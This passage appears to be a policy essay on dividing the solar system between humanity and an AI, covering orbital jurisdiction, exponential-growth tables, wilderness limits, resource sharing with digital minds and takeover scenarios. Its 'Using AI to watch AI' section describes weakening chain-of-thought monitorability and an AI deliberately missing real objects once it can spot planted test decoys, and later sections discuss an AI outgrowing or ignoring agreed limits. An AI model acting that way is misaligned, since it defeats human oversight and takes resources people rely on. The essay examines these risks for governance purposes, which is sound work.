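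It is unclear which country must supervise a data centre in orbit. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) assigns the duty to the country that launched the satellite, while Project DISCO, a technology policy site, says it usually falls to the country where the operator is registered. The United States licenses launches and radio use but has no specific rules for AI data centres in space. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* would place an orbital data centre under the laws of the country that registered it, like a ship at sea. That works as long as a country has registered the machine and can still control it.

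Power Magazine adds that the treaties regulate hardware but not cybersecurity or control over data processing. An inspector could therefore visit an AI's base on an asteroid and have no right to learn what its computers were doing. Inspectors must also give notice before a visit, which would give the AI time to prepare. The treaty has no inspectorate, so a partition would need a new agreement with continuous monitoring and a right to examine the machines.

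### Using AI to watch AI

Watching the whole solar system would produce far more images than people could examine, so AI systems would probably examine most of them. They might also have to judge whether an unfamiliar machine on an asteroid was a telescope or a weapon. People would again be relying on what AI systems told them.

Something similar already happens inside data centres, where one advanced AI typically checks another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute's tests suggest that such checks are getting less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

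OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic training helps models reason without writing their steps down, and that later training can give them more control over what they do write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect that, overall, they will make more intelligent models harder to monitor. An inspector who asked an AI in the asteroid belt to show its reasoning might therefore get a record with important steps missing.

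This is a reason to rely on measurements that people can understand without much help. A simple program can compare the heat from an asteroid with last year's figure, and several countries can run it separately on the same images. People could also add fake warm objects to the images without telling the AI that examines them. If the AI missed many of these objects, people would know not to trust it. If it reported them all, it would have shown that it can find such objects, but it might still deliberately overlook a real one if it could tell which ones were fake.

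## Where the line should be drawn and how long it would last

Even if people could check a boundary perfectly, they might soon have to redraw it, because an industry that keeps doubling eventually fills any region. The table shows how long power use would take to grow from humanity's current 2 × 10¹³ watts to several higher levels.

| Level of power use | Doublings | Doubling every 20 years | Every 5 years | Every year |
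|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs (the example heat cap) | 2.6 | 52 years | 13 years | 3 years |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 5.9 | 120 years | 30 years | 6 years |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 12.6 | 250 years | 63 years | 13 years |
| One eighth of the Sun's output | 41 | 820 years | 210 years | 41 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 880 years | 220 years | 44 years |

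An AI industry that started with the 47 gigawatts data centres used in 2024 would need about nine more doublings to reach each level.

World iron production has doubled roughly every 20 years since the early Industrial Revolution, and data centres' electricity use now doubles in a little under five years. The one-year column comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. With the production methods of 2017, such an economy could double its output about once a year, or every 20 months if half the output went to people instead of new machines. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with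 current technology.

These figures are for factories on Earth, and nobody has similar tables for asteroids. Growth would also be slower at first, since Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years.

Growth at a constant rate has to end soon after the last row, because the next star is more than four light years away. Even if machines spread outward at the speed of light, the number of stars they could reach would grow only as the cube of time. After 86 years, that number would grow by less than 3.5% a year.

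### Leaving seven eighths alone

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that humanity should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material as long as growth stays exponential. Once one eighth is in use, three more doublings would use all of it. Elvis and Milligan want people to agree on the limit centuries before it is needed, because they think people are bad at noticing such a shortage in time and that a limit is easier to adopt before anyone has a stake in breaking it.

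One eighth of the asteroid belt would still include more than a million times as much iron as all the known reserves on Earth. If use grew by 3.5% a year, people would reach the one-eighth limit in an estimated 400 years and then have 60 years to switch to an economy that needed no new material. Going farther out would add little time, because use would double about every 20 years. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, which would allow about three more doublings. The Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets, would add about four.

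The next table shows the same calculation for faster growth, assuming that asteroid mining starts at 2.2 billion tonnes of ore a year, the amount that iron mines on Earth produced in 2016.

| Doubling time | Time to use one eighth of the belt's iron | Time left before it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 420 years | 60 years |
| 5 years | 115 years | 15 years |
| 20 months | 41 years | 5 years |
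| 1 year | 25 years | 3 years |

Three years is less than half the time the FCC gave SpaceX to put its first Starmind satellite into its assigned orbit.

One eighth is therefore the right place to stop only if growth is slow. To keep 60 years of warning, an industry that doubled every five years would have to stop at 1/4,096 of the belt. One that doubled every year would have to stop after mining about two tonnes of rock. Elvis and Milligan chose three doublings partly because forecasts get worse further ahead, so an earlier warning might seem like a false alarm. Their choice is reasonable for a human economy, but at the speeds Binder expects, a rule would have to limit the growth rate itself.

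They would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons and by mass in the asteroid belt. Leaving more alone elsewhere could offset heavy use in one place, and a tonne from Ceres might count double to encourage mining of smaller asteroids. They also want a thorough survey before anyone chooses which eighth to use. Visiting each of the solar system's nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years at the present rate of about 15 missions a decade. An AI industry that doubled every year would use up the belt's iron a century before those visits were finished.

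Elvis and Milligan wrote their one-eighth principle for humanity and didn't consider an AI with its own region. If the AI's mining didn't count toward the eighth, the limit wouldn't apply to the fastest-growing industry. If it did count, humans and the AI would have to divide the eighth between them and leave the rest alone.

### Who should get what

The simplest division would be based on present use. Humans would keep what they use now, including their land and their 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the AI would get everything else. But a company or an AI that expected this rule would have a reason to grab as much as possible before it took effect.

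Dividing space by present wealth would also reward grabbing. *If the stars were given out today* imagines dividing the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies this way. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so a person would get one galaxy for every $25,000 they own, and Bernard Arnault would get nearly seven million. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that such differences matter even if everyone is rich by today's standards. If people can someday live for as long as they have energy to run their minds, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

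Equal shares of the Sun's output would give each of 8.2 billion people about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 2,300 times what all of humanity uses now. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives everyone a claim on space that they may sell. One reader estimates each claim at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The *Contra* post compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It suggests banning such sales, or allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and deciding about each further 1,000 later.

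The scenario can share space among people because its AI systems are on their side. If each AI system could also claim an equal share, humans would soon have almost nothing. If there were a million AI systems and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber people after 13 months, and people would have 0.1% of the total after 23 months. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes treating copies as a single owner, but someone would have to decide when two copies that had learned different things became two owners.

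If only humans count, dividing resources by need would set aside very little for them. Letting everyone use as much energy as Americans do now would take about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. But this leaves no room for growth, which is the argument for a reserve for future humans. If human energy use kept growing at its average rate of the past 75 years, it would reach about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts in 500 years. That is far too much to release on Earth, but only about a hundred-millionth of the Sun's output. A reserve in space could be tiny by an AI's standards and still last people for centuries.

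### What AI systems might be owed

An AI might also have a moral claim to resources, whether or not it was strong enough to take them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious and have interests that matter. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and its designers could leave out much of the pain and boredom. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

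A rule that gave resources to whoever would benefit most would give nearly everything to digital minds if they benefited more than humans do. An equal basic income would also fail, because rapid copying of digital minds would push it below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many non-utilitarians face this problem too, since ideas like equal treatment and the freedom to reproduce are enough to cause it.

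*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* replies that the paper confuses the strength of one mind's claim with the combined claims of many. A mind has a stronger individual claim than a human if it enjoys life a thousand times more, but a thousand ordinary minds have a stronger claim only if their claims are added together, which some moral views reject. The objection weakens the argument from copying, but not the arguments from speed or pleasure.

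As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Judged by total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They think it may also be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as having everything themselves, because the total would be so large. The human share of the Sun's output alone would be nearly two billion times the energy humanity uses now. If energy use kept growing at its average rate over the past 75 years, people would outgrow that share in about 900 years. The Sun's whole output, 10,000 times as much, would last them less than 400 years longer.

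Such a division would be hard to keep in place once digital minds outnumber people. Limits on copying would help, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that these limits needn't be unfair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by making parents prove that they could support each child. They also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. That might be more reliable, but it's unclear how much these minds' consent would mean if they had been designed to give it.

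### Places with no owner

Some people would say that an unused asteroid should stay unused. Likavčan (2025) reviews several versions of this view in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed parks on other planets, partly to protect future science and partly because the places may have value in themselves. Woodruff Sullivan goes further, opposing any physical or biological harm to any planetary body. He argues that humans don't know enough to improve another world, and that scientists learn more by watching one develop than by changing it irreversibly.

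If applied strictly, Sullivan's rule would stop an AI from mining even one asteroid. The AI would then have to get its material from Earth, where people live, so this kind of protection conflicts with partition.

Likavčan sees the solar system, including the Earth and its life, as a construction site that has always been changing, not as a pristine wilderness. He treats conservation as one way of taking part in that change, and therefore prefers practical protocols to absolute rules. The Committee on Space Research already has such a protocol, which sorts missions by their risk of contaminating places that matter to the study of life. It is least strict about certain rocky asteroids and strictest about landing on Mars and the moons Europa and Enceladus. A partition could open those asteroids to the AI and close the other three worlds, though it would need separate rules to protect landscapes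 that have nothing to do with life.

### What humans would give up

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the solar system for humans forever. Its argument is that people can't think clearly about what the rest of the universe should be like while they fear being replaced. A guaranteed home would remove much of that fear, and it would take up only one star system out of perhaps 10²⁴. (Ord's figures give closer to 10²¹, but this hardly affects the argument.)

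In that proposal, humans are in charge and choose to set the reserve aside. An AI that took over and left humans the solar system would divide space the same way, but humans would have no say over anything outside it.

How much people would lose by keeping only the solar system depends on how they value additional resources. If each star is worth as much as the last, they lose practically everything. If each doubling of resources is worth as much as the last, they lose much less. Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 115 times to match the output of all the reachable stars. The solar system allows 44 of those doublings, or 38%. The Earth alone, under the example heat cap, allows fewer than three.

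So people who would gladly give up the galaxies still have a good reason to ask for more than the Earth. Under that cap, the planet could support about 13 billion people using as much energy as Americans do, but only if no AI released heat there. Space near the Earth would let humanity keep growing for centuries without warming the planet.

Greenblatt and Soares both think that humanity would lose a great deal even if it survived an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* warns that surviving humans would still lose their power and that the future would probably be much less good. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that it doesn't much matter whether humanity ends up with a spare asteroid, a place in an alien zoo or even a star, compared with losing the rest of the reachable universe. Carl Shulman replies that most people care much more about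 whether they and their families will be killed, and that an AI could give humans more than the solar system while giving up very little. Soares suspects that people would change their priorities if they thought about it longer.

This is mostly a disagreement about values, and Shulman is probably right about what most people want now. But future people can't take part in such a poll. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that almost all of humanity's long-run future could lie in space, so anyone who cares as much about people not yet born as about people alive today has a strong reason to side with Soares.

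Humans would also depend on a much stronger neighbour. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people living on whatever a superintelligence allotted them could still make their own decisions, just as the laws of physics govern every atom in a person without coercing anyone. But a superintelligence could reduce the allotment, whereas the laws of physics don't change. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that today's property rights would survive such an AI. Binder gives the human example of rulers who live off oil wells instead of taxes, and so can ignore their people and often do. An AI with its own asteroids would need humans even less than those rulers need their people.

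### Fixed lines, moving lines and caps on effects

A fixed line on the Earth would fail first, because heat crosses it. An AI industry that started at 47 gigawatts and doubled every year would reach the example heat cap in about 11 years, even if it stayed within its own desert.

Fixed lines in space would last longer. An AI that could use only the asteroid belt would run out of iron after about 480 years if it doubled every 20 years, or 28 years if it doubled every year. By then it would be stronger than ever, and it would have to recycle or cross the line.

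A line that moves as the AI grows avoids that moment, but people have to agree on each move, and they are slow to agree. After almost 60 years, countries still don't agree on how to interpret the Outer Space Treaty's principle that space should benefit everyone. According to The Space Review, the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on space mining. If each new agreement took five years, an AI that doubled every year would be 32 times larger by the next one. Before long it could ignore the talks. For a fast-growing AI, a moving line could therefore fail sooner than a fixed line in space.

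Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. That would let people correct mistakes while they were still in charge. However, when a temporary agreement with an AI expires, the stronger party has the advantage in setting new terms, and an AI that keeps growing more powerful could by then be the stronger party.

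A price on resources could adjust without new negotiations. Harsimony (2022), in *Georgism in Space*, suggests charging anyone who extracts energy from nature a fee per unit and paying the money out to citizens. Humans would then gain whenever the AI grew. But like Moravec's tax on machine companies, the fee works only if someone can make the AI pay.

It might be better to limit growth directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that in *AI 2040*, countries restrict AI-driven growth to closely monitored economic zones, partly to stop one country from overtaking another. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage over China's in ten years. An equal split between humans and an AI would become lopsided in the same way. Binder doubts that such restraint could last, because a country that allowed the machines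 would have four times its neighbours' output with a two-year lead.

Caps on the shade, heat and debris that reach humans would probably last longest, because the AI could keep growing by moving outward. Under the example heat cap, moving its collectors from 2.13 AU to Neptune's distance would allow about seven more doublings. After that, it could expand to other stars without sending more heat to Earth. People could also measure the sunlight and heat on their own side of the boundary with their own instruments.

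But a cap protects only the quantity it covers, so it would let an AI take every planet and asteroid except the Earth, leaving nothing for humans who later wanted to expand. They would also need a reserved region, and its boundary would face the same pressure as any other fixed line in space. The rules would still have to limit how quickly the AI grew near the Earth, so that it didn't overshoot the caps.

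Borders between stars would be even harder to enforce, because a response from another star would take years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that each probe carry a superintelligent guard that stops colonists from seizing other people's resources and prevents any new probe from leaving without a copy of the guard. The guard would also prevent a wasteful race for unclaimed stars and block any experiment that might set off destruction that spreads at the speed of light, which no border could stop. Forethought concedes that this could make bad rules permanent and that one bug could affect every copy, and it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Anyone who could give those guarantees could probably also build an AI that stayed in the asteroid belt.
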